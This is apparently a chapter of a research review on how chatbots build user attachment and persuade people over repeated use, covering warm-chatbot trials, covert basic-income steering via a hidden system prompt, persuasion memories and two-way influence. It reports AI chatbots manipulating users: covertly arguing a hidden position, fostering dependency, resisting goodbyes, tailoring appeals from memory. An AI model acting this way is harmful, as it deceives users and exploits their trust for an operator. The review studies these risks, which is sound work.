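Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure people get from an experience, from *wanting*, their drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warm chatbot could create a similar gap between wanting and liking.

Their trial used the five steered versions of a chatbot described earlier, from a cold, formal one (λ = −1) to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own (λ = 1). The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,996 began. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up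 survey about a month later.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. On a 100-point scale, participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, about half because people tired of the warm versions and the rest because they came to like the cold ones. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

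The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week that their conversations were over. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It grew over the month with every version, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it could reflect a deepening bond or an ordinary dislike of endings. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell over the same month, and faster with the warmer versions, though one would expect it to rise in a deepening friendship.

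The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Altogether, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because the coldest version also received many. People may therefore have said goodbye partly out of politeness.

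Participants who had used the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. A single session with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

Nearly a quarter of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is one in every 11 when people have personal conversations with a warm chatbot, as they do on companion apps, instead of discussing policy with a cold one. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it is not a diagnosis, and because they classified people by the direction of the change, someone whose feelings shifted only slightly could count.

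Talking to a warm chatbot for a month had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being. The average difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

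Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than in the warmest version, which put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that they had become more relationship-seeking each year since 2023. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. An operator who wanted attached users would therefore need a chatbot only somewhat warmer than usual, and few users would find it strange.

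### Whether people come to prefer AI to other people

An operator gains more from a bond if users start turning to the chatbot for things they used to discuss with friends. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three short studies and a month-long trial.

In the short studies, 1,951 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, mostly because they expected it to be less judgemental. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support clearly above a human's. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI, so the difference seems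 to come from people's expectations.

Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose it next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The paper's counts suggest that the AI did little to win people over, since 68% of those assigned to it had already chosen it beforehand. In the human group, the share choosing the AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared, or at least less judgemental.

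The month-long trial is stronger evidence of a shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues ran it with OpenAI, which gave access to the conversations. They assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

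| Conversation topic | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Daily chatbot use alone did not change people's preferences, since those of the impersonal group hardly changed. The open-ended group's preferences did change, although nobody had told its members to discuss their feelings. Only the personal group's decline in choosing a human was significantly larger than the impersonal group's. Even in the personal group, far more people would still choose a human than an AI.

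The trial began with 2,539 people, but the researchers excluded most of them because they missed tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who found the daily chats tiresome were presumably more likely to drop out, so the figures may overstate the shift in a wider population. The preferences are also self-reported, and the researchers did not check whether participants went on to confide less in friends.

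People whose conversations contained more validation, affection and empathy from ChatGPT were more likely to choose AI at the end. An operator could increase these qualities. However, the researchers did not vary them at random, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided in it more and so received more sympathy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did set the AI's style. After three weeks with a flattering AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

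### A year of using Character.AI

Month-long trials cannot show the effects of using a companion for much longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later, when only 439 (37%) responded.

That figure is the share of participants who stayed in the study, not the share who kept using the app. About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website by then. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots and 331, or three-quarters, were still using them. Three-quarters is not a reliable estimate for all users, because the most intensive users were less likely to return and the people who returned had lower well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, but could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

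Among those who returned, heavier use in the first survey predicted more use for companionship and more self-disclosure a year later. It also predicted who was still using the chatbots, while having come for companionship did not. People may therefore become attached to a chatbot they first used for amusement. This would benefit an operator, who could attract users with games or characters and let them become attached later.

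Users who kept up more social engagement with the chatbots reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of that link. The associations were small. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbots replaced friends or people who were losing touch with friends turned to the chatbots.

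### The case for companionship

Companion chatbots seem to help some people. De Freitas and colleagues report that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. They draw on earlier work in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies in which users reported better mood or fewer suicidal thoughts. Some users may also have nobody else to talk to late at night.

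The month-long British trial does not refute this. It compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it could not show how either affected people who would otherwise have had no chatbot. The comparison with people who had only one session comes closer to showing this, and it found that people who discussed personal matters for a month were no better off. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Most participants, a cross-section of British adults, were also probably not very lonely, and an average effect of zero can include some people who benefited and others who were harmed. The trial does count against the claim that a warmer manner is good for users in general.

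A companion can also comfort users without resisting when they say goodbye, as Flourish did in all 200 of its tested conversations. The benefits of companionship are therefore a weak justification for pressuring users to stay.

### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

The studies above show that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment, that a manipulative reply can delay a user's departure, and that personal conversations can raise people's stated preference for AI. So far, it is mostly an inference that attached users are also easier to steer on other matters, such as which fund to buy or whom to vote for. One reason to expect this is that people take advice from friends that they would ignore from a stranger.

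Some of the evidence concerns warmth in a single conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which warm and competent chatbots were better at getting people to donate to charity, and in which warmth made people more likely to accept an AI's answer when they were unsure. But a pleasant manner may persuade for reasons unrelated to a bond. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt closer to a chatbot gave more to its charity, about €1 more for each point of closeness. This correlation does not show that closeness caused the donations, because generous people may feel closer to whoever is asking.

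The British trial is the closest to a test. Participants with the warm versions reported relying on the chatbot slightly more, by about 3 points on a scale that included acting on its advice. They were also a little more comfortable sharing personal information, which would give an operator more information to use. But neither result shows that the chatbot could change a user's decisions.

Kirk and colleagues collected data on that question. Every week the chatbots talked with participants about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because the researchers had assigned the level of warmth at random, the data could show whether a month with a warm chatbot makes people easier to influence than a month with a cold one. They have reserved the results for a separate paper.

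## What repeated exposure adds

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far measured the effect of a single conversation. A commercial chatbot may talk to the same person every day for years, so its operator could steer that person over hundreds of replies, too slightly in each one to attract attention. This works only if users receive the message and then accept it. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and concluded that language models did not yet seem to have much more potential for mass political persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change if it became easier to get people into persuasive conversations.

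### Why repetition might help or hurt a steer

People may accept more from a chatbot they know. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants' trust in a new chatbot platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month, more than their trust in AI generally did. Regular use may also weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people practised telling true information from false with an AI's help over four weeks and became steadily worse at judging new items without it.

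A chatbot with a memory can also learn how to persuade a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes such a memory for an AI agent that sells insurance. The memory records what was said in each conversation, how persuadable the customer seems, what concessions came up in negotiation, and how well logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have worked. If a customer ignored statistics one year but responded to a story about a flooded house, the agent could begin with a story the next year.

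Finally, small effects might add up. Suppose each exposure moves a user by *d*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the total approaches

total effect = d / (1 − r)

If each exposure has an effect of 0.1 SD and 40% of it remains after a month, the total effect of monthly exposure levels off at about 0.17 SD. With weekly exposure, about 80% remains from one exposure to the next, and the total approaches 0.5 SD. Frequent exposure could therefore have a large cumulative effect even though each effect fades. But the formula assumes that the tenth exposure works as well as the first, which is doubtful when a user has already heard the argument.

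An operator may also struggle to expose users to its message often, because they may rarely mention the subject. A chatbot that keeps raising it unprompted will look as odd as Grok did in May 2025. Each repetition also gives users another chance to notice a pattern, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people resist a chatbot they believe is biased.

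### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated exposure directly in the summer of 2026. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform through paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

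The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The remaining 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

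The model had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then add one or two sentences as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". A user who asked whether AI threatened accountancy jobs might have got a normal answer and then a remark that a basic income could support people while they retrained.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a response to unemployment caused by their products. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Only 60% of the group ever saw a mention, even after the researchers added the economics story and conversation starters described earlier. The researchers estimate that reaching the same number of people without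 these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

People whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it, because arguments against the policy were harder to fit in naturally.

The final survey measured attitudes with three questions on five-point scales. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion.

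| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.069 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 SD |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

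The confidence interval for the covert group, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, touches zero. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers chose in advance to use a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. The estimated shift of one percentage point in the hypothetical vote is even less certain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The effect also showed no sign of growing over time. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none distinguishable from zero. These surveys included only one of the three questions, and most took place before the researchers had increased exposure, so slow growth would have been hard to see.

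The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had a larger effect on people with more exposure. They replayed participants' conversations from the first month to predict how often each person would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. During the experiment, the third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings.

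However, 1.87 conversations is still very few. Many mentions of basic income didn't argue the assigned side. People across the whole covert group averaged only about 1.2 conversations that did, and more than half had none. The experiment is strong evidence that a discreet chatbot gets few chances to argue about a policy like this one, but it could not show what effect 20 or 50 arguments would have.

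### The effect on the people reached

The average of 0.034 SD includes the 40% of people who never saw a mention. If the hidden instruction had no effect on them, the whole shift came from the other 60%:

effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is still less than a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. The assumption is plausible because the instruction concerned only basic income, but it could be wrong if the instruction also affected answers about welfare or taxes that never mentioned the policy.

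Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation, but counted only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. On this estimate, the rarity of persuasive conversations explains only a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion, leaving a fivefold gap unexplained.

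Length probably explains some of the difference between the covert and overt chatbots. The covert chatbot typically used about a quarter as many words on basic income as the overt one did, and earlier experiments found that conversations with more factual claims persuade people more. Persuasion may not increase in proportion to length, but a brief aside leaves little room for evidence or for answering an objection.

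The two measurements also differed in timing. Participants rated basic income right after the overt conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last mention of it weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the average effect was 0.099 SD, and the estimate for those it had actually tried to persuade was 0.14 SD. Extending the window to seven days lowered these figures to 0.059 and 0.087 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who happened to discuss money just before the survey may have differed from the rest, but it is what one would expect if the effect of each mention faded within days.

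The overt effect would have faded too. If it faded as in the British political experiments, where about 40% of the effect survived a month, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.14. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have measured the fading, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap is between a fresh overt effect and a partly faded covert one, so the difference in lasting influence may be considerably smaller.

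### What participants noticed

Participants in the covert group noticed the steering only slightly. Compared with the control group, they were 0.13 SD more likely to say the platform was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to find it biased. For the overt conversation, these differences were 1.55 and 1.28 SD.

People in the covert group were also slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, by 0.11 SD on each measure. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could deter companies. The evidence for this is mixed, because the group trusted the platform as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. Some may have stayed because they were paid. Participants also knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, while customers of an ordinary chatbot would have less reason to suspect this.

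An operator could argue more forcefully, but users might like the replies less. The researchers took 437 opening messages that the covert chatbot had answered with a mention of basic income, and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. This was a simulation, so it does not show that real users would have stopped using the overt chatbot.

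### How long changed beliefs last

A side experiment on the same platform shows how hidden steering can fade. In late July 2026, before the argument about basic income began, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to chatbots with one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One instruction was to argue that social media is beneficial, guide web searches towards supporting evidence and never disclose this bias. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot to ensure the subject came up.

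During the experiment, the one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, and over the next five weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. People's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful stayed about 0.1 SD lower for two months. Users may rarely have reason to check a claim about what scientists think, but they keep learning whether they like social media by using it.

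The effects of overt persuasion can last well beyond the one month covered by the follow-ups described earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, recontacting 2,782 people between five and ten months after they had discussed a policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

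The effect on beliefs evidently doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 60% of it disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 14% did. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion while a few keep the new one, or perhaps everyone keeps a small part of the change. The average could be the same in both cases. But an operator would need to reinforce a small shift in everyone before a vote or purchase, and wouldn't need to persuade a few lasting converts again.

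Effects on behaviour may be shorter-lived. In the same project, AI persuaded people to give more to Save the Children immediately after a conversation, but about four and a half months later the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The subject and the comparison also matter. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook-style explanation for correcting false beliefs. The dialogue worked better at first. Two months later its advantage had shrunk, but both groups were still better informed than a control group. By contrast, in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI conversation encouraged people to recognise that they might be wrong, and the improvement in their humility scores was the same two weeks later. Two weeks is a short test, and people may meet fewer arguments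 against a general attitude to their own opinions than against a view on taxes.

How long a chatbot's influence lasts also depends on what the user hears afterwards. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a quick and thorough correction reversed the beliefs that an AI had promoted. A chatbot that someone consults every day could instead repeat the original claim whenever the user began to doubt it.

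There is little evidence on this kind of repeated argument. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that could help. Italian adults debated one assigned topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and after each session reported how far they felt their opinions had changed. The model pointed out fallacies in their arguments and had instructions never to let them change the subject. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, so the data mostly come from people willing to return to an argument.

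### What a chatbot's memory changes

A chatbot that remembers its users might gain influence by seeming closer to them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested some of the steps this would require. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics that included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

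The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first started every conversation with no information about the participant or their earlier conversations. The second received a summary of all the participant's earlier conversations, updated every night. The third received a profile of the participant that another model had written from a long questionnaire about their personality, life events, politics, values and hobbies.

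Participants felt about 0.19 SD closer to the chatbot with each session, and rated it more competent and useful. This happened with all three versions, and neither memory nor the profile made closeness grow faster. The researchers attribute the change to repeated exposure. But the topic also changed every day, so part of the increase could be due to what people were discussing.

Memory did seem to affect how much people disclosed. The researchers counted pieces of personal information in the messages, and the number rose over the week in every group, but faster with the version that had memory. People using that version did not report having more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. The average difference over the whole week was small, about 3.3 disclosures with memory compared with 3.0 without it, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

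On the last day, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. Those who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of the impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat the results on disclosure counts and plausible suggestions as exploratory. They made many such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so a few differences would appear by chance.

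After the first session, people using either personalised version of the chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people using the ordinary one. The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise replies may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups, fastest among people whose chatbot had the profile.

Kirk and colleagues had also found, in their month-long British trial, that memory did not affect a chatbot's appeal, though it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. Together, the two studies give little support to the idea that memory alone creates a strong bond, but a chatbot that learns more about its users has more information it could later use to steer them.

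Neither result measures persuasion. The Google DeepMind chatbot had no hidden goal, and its memory held facts about the user, not a record of which arguments had worked. A memory like the one in *MERIT* could have quite different effects. Greater trust also may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the groups.

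### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into a persuasive conversation. The evidence supports this for political issues that people seldom discuss. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

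Simon (2026) similarly argues, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence outside a study. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, saying that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. This absence is stronger evidence against large, crude campaigns than against small, covert ones, because steering that moved a few per cent of users would be difficult to find without access to the chatbot's instructions.

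Even a small average effect could matter if a company applied it to millions of people. A shift of one percentage point in a two-candidate race changes the margin by two points, enough to decide a close election. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could shift votes this much, because its estimate for a hypothetical vote was very uncertain and opinions of candidates are usually firmer than opinions of basic income. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, but say that an effect as small as theirs could still matter in a close one.

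Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, such as paying people for the conversations and choosing a policy on which few had settled views. But the chatbot argued in only a sentence or two, and the researchers steered it through the system prompt alone, which made persuasion harder. An operator could also train the model to persuade or slant its sources. Promoting a general political outlook instead of one policy would give the operator far more opportunities to persuade users, but it would also leave evidence of the slant in many more answers.

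The conclusion is least certain for subjects that users bring up themselves. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that hid its lean on the subject of social media still moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income. This suggests that a company could have a meaningful effect without overt persuasion, although Velez and colleagues write that it could not. They regard the test as similar to overt persuasion because they had paid people to discuss the subject. But the chatbot still hid its lean from users, and an operator would not need to pay someone to ask about a product they already wanted to buy.

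Money is one such subject. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans for *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) and gave a random half up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. The assistant had no hidden goal and the study did not test repeated conversations, but it shows that brief advice can affect behaviour when it answers a question people already have.

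Research on hidden incentives in everyday advice has mostly measured immediate effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) recorded participants' beliefs straight after they talked to a chatbot, and its researchers say they do not know whether the changes lasted even for hours. The e-book experiment described earlier also covered only one shopping session.

A chatbot can sell something without changing the user's beliefs for long, however. Someone who buys a year's supply of a supplement has spent the money even if their enthusiasm fades within days, and they may ask the same chatbot what to buy when the supply runs out. The field experiment on basic income did not test this kind of repetition, in which the user asks for advice each time and the effect has to last only until they place the order.

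## How user and model change each other

The studies described so far measured how far a chatbot moved its users, but users also change the chatbot's replies. If someone tells the investing chatbot that the sponsored fund's charges are outrageous, its next reply may praise the fund less. Researchers call this two-way change bidirectional influence. It could weaken an operator's influence if users can argue the chatbot out of the position it was designed to promote. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with what its users already think could also strengthen opinions that nobody set out to promote.

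### Rating both sides of a debate

Researchers can measure influence in both directions by asking both the person and the model for their positions. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 US adults and gave each one a contested proposal from a list of 50, such as making community service compulsory in high schools. Participants rated their agreement before being randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group read a statement arguing against their view and could search the web. The second group debated the proposal for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose them. The third group debated a personalised version that also had details such as their age, occupation and personality, and the argument they had written for their own side.

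Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again and the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate it too. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale.

| Group | Change in the person's rating | Change in GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the standard chatbot changed by 0.12 points more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o moved by 1.2 points after adjustment for topic, or 1.46 when personalised. The person and the model ended closer together in 133 of the 166 debates, and in 89 of those the model moved more than the person.

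The paper reports analysing 259 people, but its groups of 83, 84 and 82 add up to 249, which is also the number used in the regressions. This looks like a slip and does not affect the averages.

The chatbot may still have persuaded some participants despite the small difference between the groups. The control group had also read an argument against their view, so the 0.12 points measure what a debate adds to a written statement. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o was more persuasive than reading its message by two or three points out of 100, or roughly 0.1 on a five-point scale. Jiang's result is similar, but the measures differ because Jiang and colleagues counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. A participant whose opinion hardened therefore counted the same as one who gave way.

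The model's change is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o began at one end of the scale, so any change, including an error in its final rating, counted as movement towards the user. When the researchers checked 50 of its closing arguments, the model's rating exactly matched the agreed label for only 66%. The evidence that personalisation made the model give way more is weaker still. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

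### Personal stories and what users noticed

Jiang and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4.1, to label each turn of the debates. It recorded whether the speaker had shifted since their previous message, and which of ten persuasive strategies the other side had used in between. Both people and GPT-4o shifted less often as a debate went on, and the decline was steeper for people. Participants were therefore more flexible during the debate than their final ratings suggest.

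Emotional appeals were the participants' most common strategy, and GPT-4o shifted after 40% of them. Personal stories were less common but also among the most effective. One participant argued for compulsory community service by saying they had done more hours of it than anyone else in their class while taking college courses and playing two sports. GPT-4o praised the story and moved towards the participant's side. One teenager's success is weak evidence for a rule covering every pupil, but a model trained to give considerate replies may rarely dispute a user's own experience.

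Among people whose opinions changed, the model messages they rated most persuasive were also personal stories, which could be the user's own stories repeated back to them. The community service volunteer rated such a reply persuasive and ended up holding the same opinion more firmly. An operator could therefore misread a high persuasiveness rating, because people may give one to a chatbot that merely agreed with them.

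Jiang and colleagues conclude that people noticed much less convergence than took place. This is doubtful, because participants rated similarity on a nine-point scale, while the researchers measured the actual gap on a five-point one. With the standard chatbot, perceived similarity rose by about 3.3 of a possible 8 points (42%), and the actual gap shrank by 1.75 of a possible 4 (44%). The researchers get a smaller figure for perception by subtracting the control group's change, though that group had read a text that never changed its position. Participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was moving towards their view. They could not tell whether it was personalised, and rated both versions about equally sycophantic.

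### Whether a concession is a change of opinion

GPT-4o's stance, meaning the position its replies expressed, changed during the debate, but it is misleading to say that its opinion changed. The researchers had assigned it a position, and its parameters stayed the same throughout, so the next user would have met opposition as strong as it was at the start.

The researchers also told GPT-4o in its system prompt that it "may evolve" its stance if the user raised compelling points. The prompt appears in an appendix to *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the preprint of the same study. A model instructed never to concede might have changed its stance much less.

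It is also uncertain whether the users' arguments caused the movement. On average, GPT-4o moved part of the way towards neutral and did not cross to the user's side. The instruction to take an extreme position may have had less effect as the conversation grew longer, so the model returned to the balanced answer it would normally give. Researchers could test this by having some users agree with the model from the start. If it still drifted towards neutral, opposing arguments could not be the reason.

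Either explanation means that users can wear down a steer in a system prompt without knowing it is there. Operators can guard against this by repeating the instruction before every reply, as Jakesch and colleagues did with their writing assistant, or by steering the model's activations, an approach that Kirk and colleagues found users' requests barely weakened. Users are also unlikely to wear down a steer they have no reason to dispute. The borrower in the mortgage example could not object to an exit charge that the chatbot never mentioned.

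### A small model of two-way influence

A simple calculation can show how these forces might combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the model leaves out most of what happens in a real conversation. The user's belief *b* and the chatbot's stance *m* both lie on a scale from 1 to 5. After each exchange they change as follows:

new b = b + α(m − b) + κ(b₀ − b)

new m = m + β(b − m) + γ(g − m)

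The user and the chatbot each move partway towards the other. The user is also pulled back towards their initial opinion, *b₀*, which their friends, habits and other reading may support, and the chatbot is pulled back towards the operator's goal, *g*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here | Data that would estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | User's original belief | 1 | A rating before the first conversation |
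| g | Operator's goal | 5 | The hidden instruction, or the chatbot's stance before the user has argued |
| α (alpha) | How far the user moves towards the chatbot | 0.02 | Ratings after each exchange, with the chatbot's stance assigned at random |
| κ (kappa) | Pull of the user's original belief | 0.04 | Repeated ratings after the persuasion stops |
| β (beta) | How far the chatbot moves towards the user | 0.2 | The chatbot's stance after scripted users argue for different positions |
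| γ (gamma) | Pull of the operator's goal | 0.2 | How far the chatbot returns to its goal once the user stops arguing |

Suppose the user starts at 1 and the chatbot at 5. In the first exchange, the user moves up by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, to 1.08, and the chatbot moves down by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, to 4.2. After ten exchanges, the user is at 1.38 and the chatbot at 3.17. A researcher who stopped there would find, much as Jiang and colleagues did, that the chatbot had moved more than the user.

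The user keeps moving after that, and the chatbot moves back up. They stop when the two forces on each of them balance, which happens at b = (m + 2)/3 for the user and m = (b + 5)/2 for the chatbot. Together these give b = 1.8 and m = 3.4. The user ends up 0.8 points closer to the goal, more than twice the shift after ten exchanges.

In general, the user's final position depends on this fraction of the distance from the original belief to the goal:

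share of the distance = αγ / [αγ + κ(β + γ)]

With the values in the table, the share is 0.004/0.020, or 20%, which is 0.8 of the four points. If the chatbot never conceded anything (β = 0), the share would rise to a third and the user would end at 2.33. Arguing back therefore reduces this user's shift by about half a point.

The pull back towards their original belief protects the user more than the chatbot's concessions do. Without that pull (κ = 0), the share is 100% and the user ends at the goal of 5, however readily the chatbot gives way. Its concessions only delay this, because it always returns to its goal. With the other values unchanged, the user moves slowly, taking about 68 exchanges to get halfway and about 210 to reach 4.5.

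People's opinions usually drift back, as the follow-up surveys in the previous section showed, so κ is unlikely to be zero for most subjects. It may be close to zero for a subject the user had never considered and discusses with nobody else. The model also treats the pull as constant, whereas in the longest follow-up a small part of the effect survived for months. It measures time in exchanges instead of days, although opinions may need time to recover. If an operator fitted 50 exchanges into one evening, the user's opinion might drift back less between them than if they were spread over a year.

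Ratings taken only before and after a conversation cannot separate α from κ. If both doubled, the user would end up in the same position, but sooner. Someone who hardly moves may be hard to persuade, or may be easily persuaded but quick to recover, and the two would respond differently to daily use. The eight-week field experiment could not separate α from κ for opinions on basic income, because most participants saw too few arguments.

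β is easier to study, since it needs no human participants. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, built a set of 8,000 conversations to measure whether models rely more on what the user has said or on their own earlier statements. They tested 26 commercial models and 26 open-weight ones. A model that relies heavily on the user's statements would have a high β, and one that sticks to its own would have a low one.

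### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

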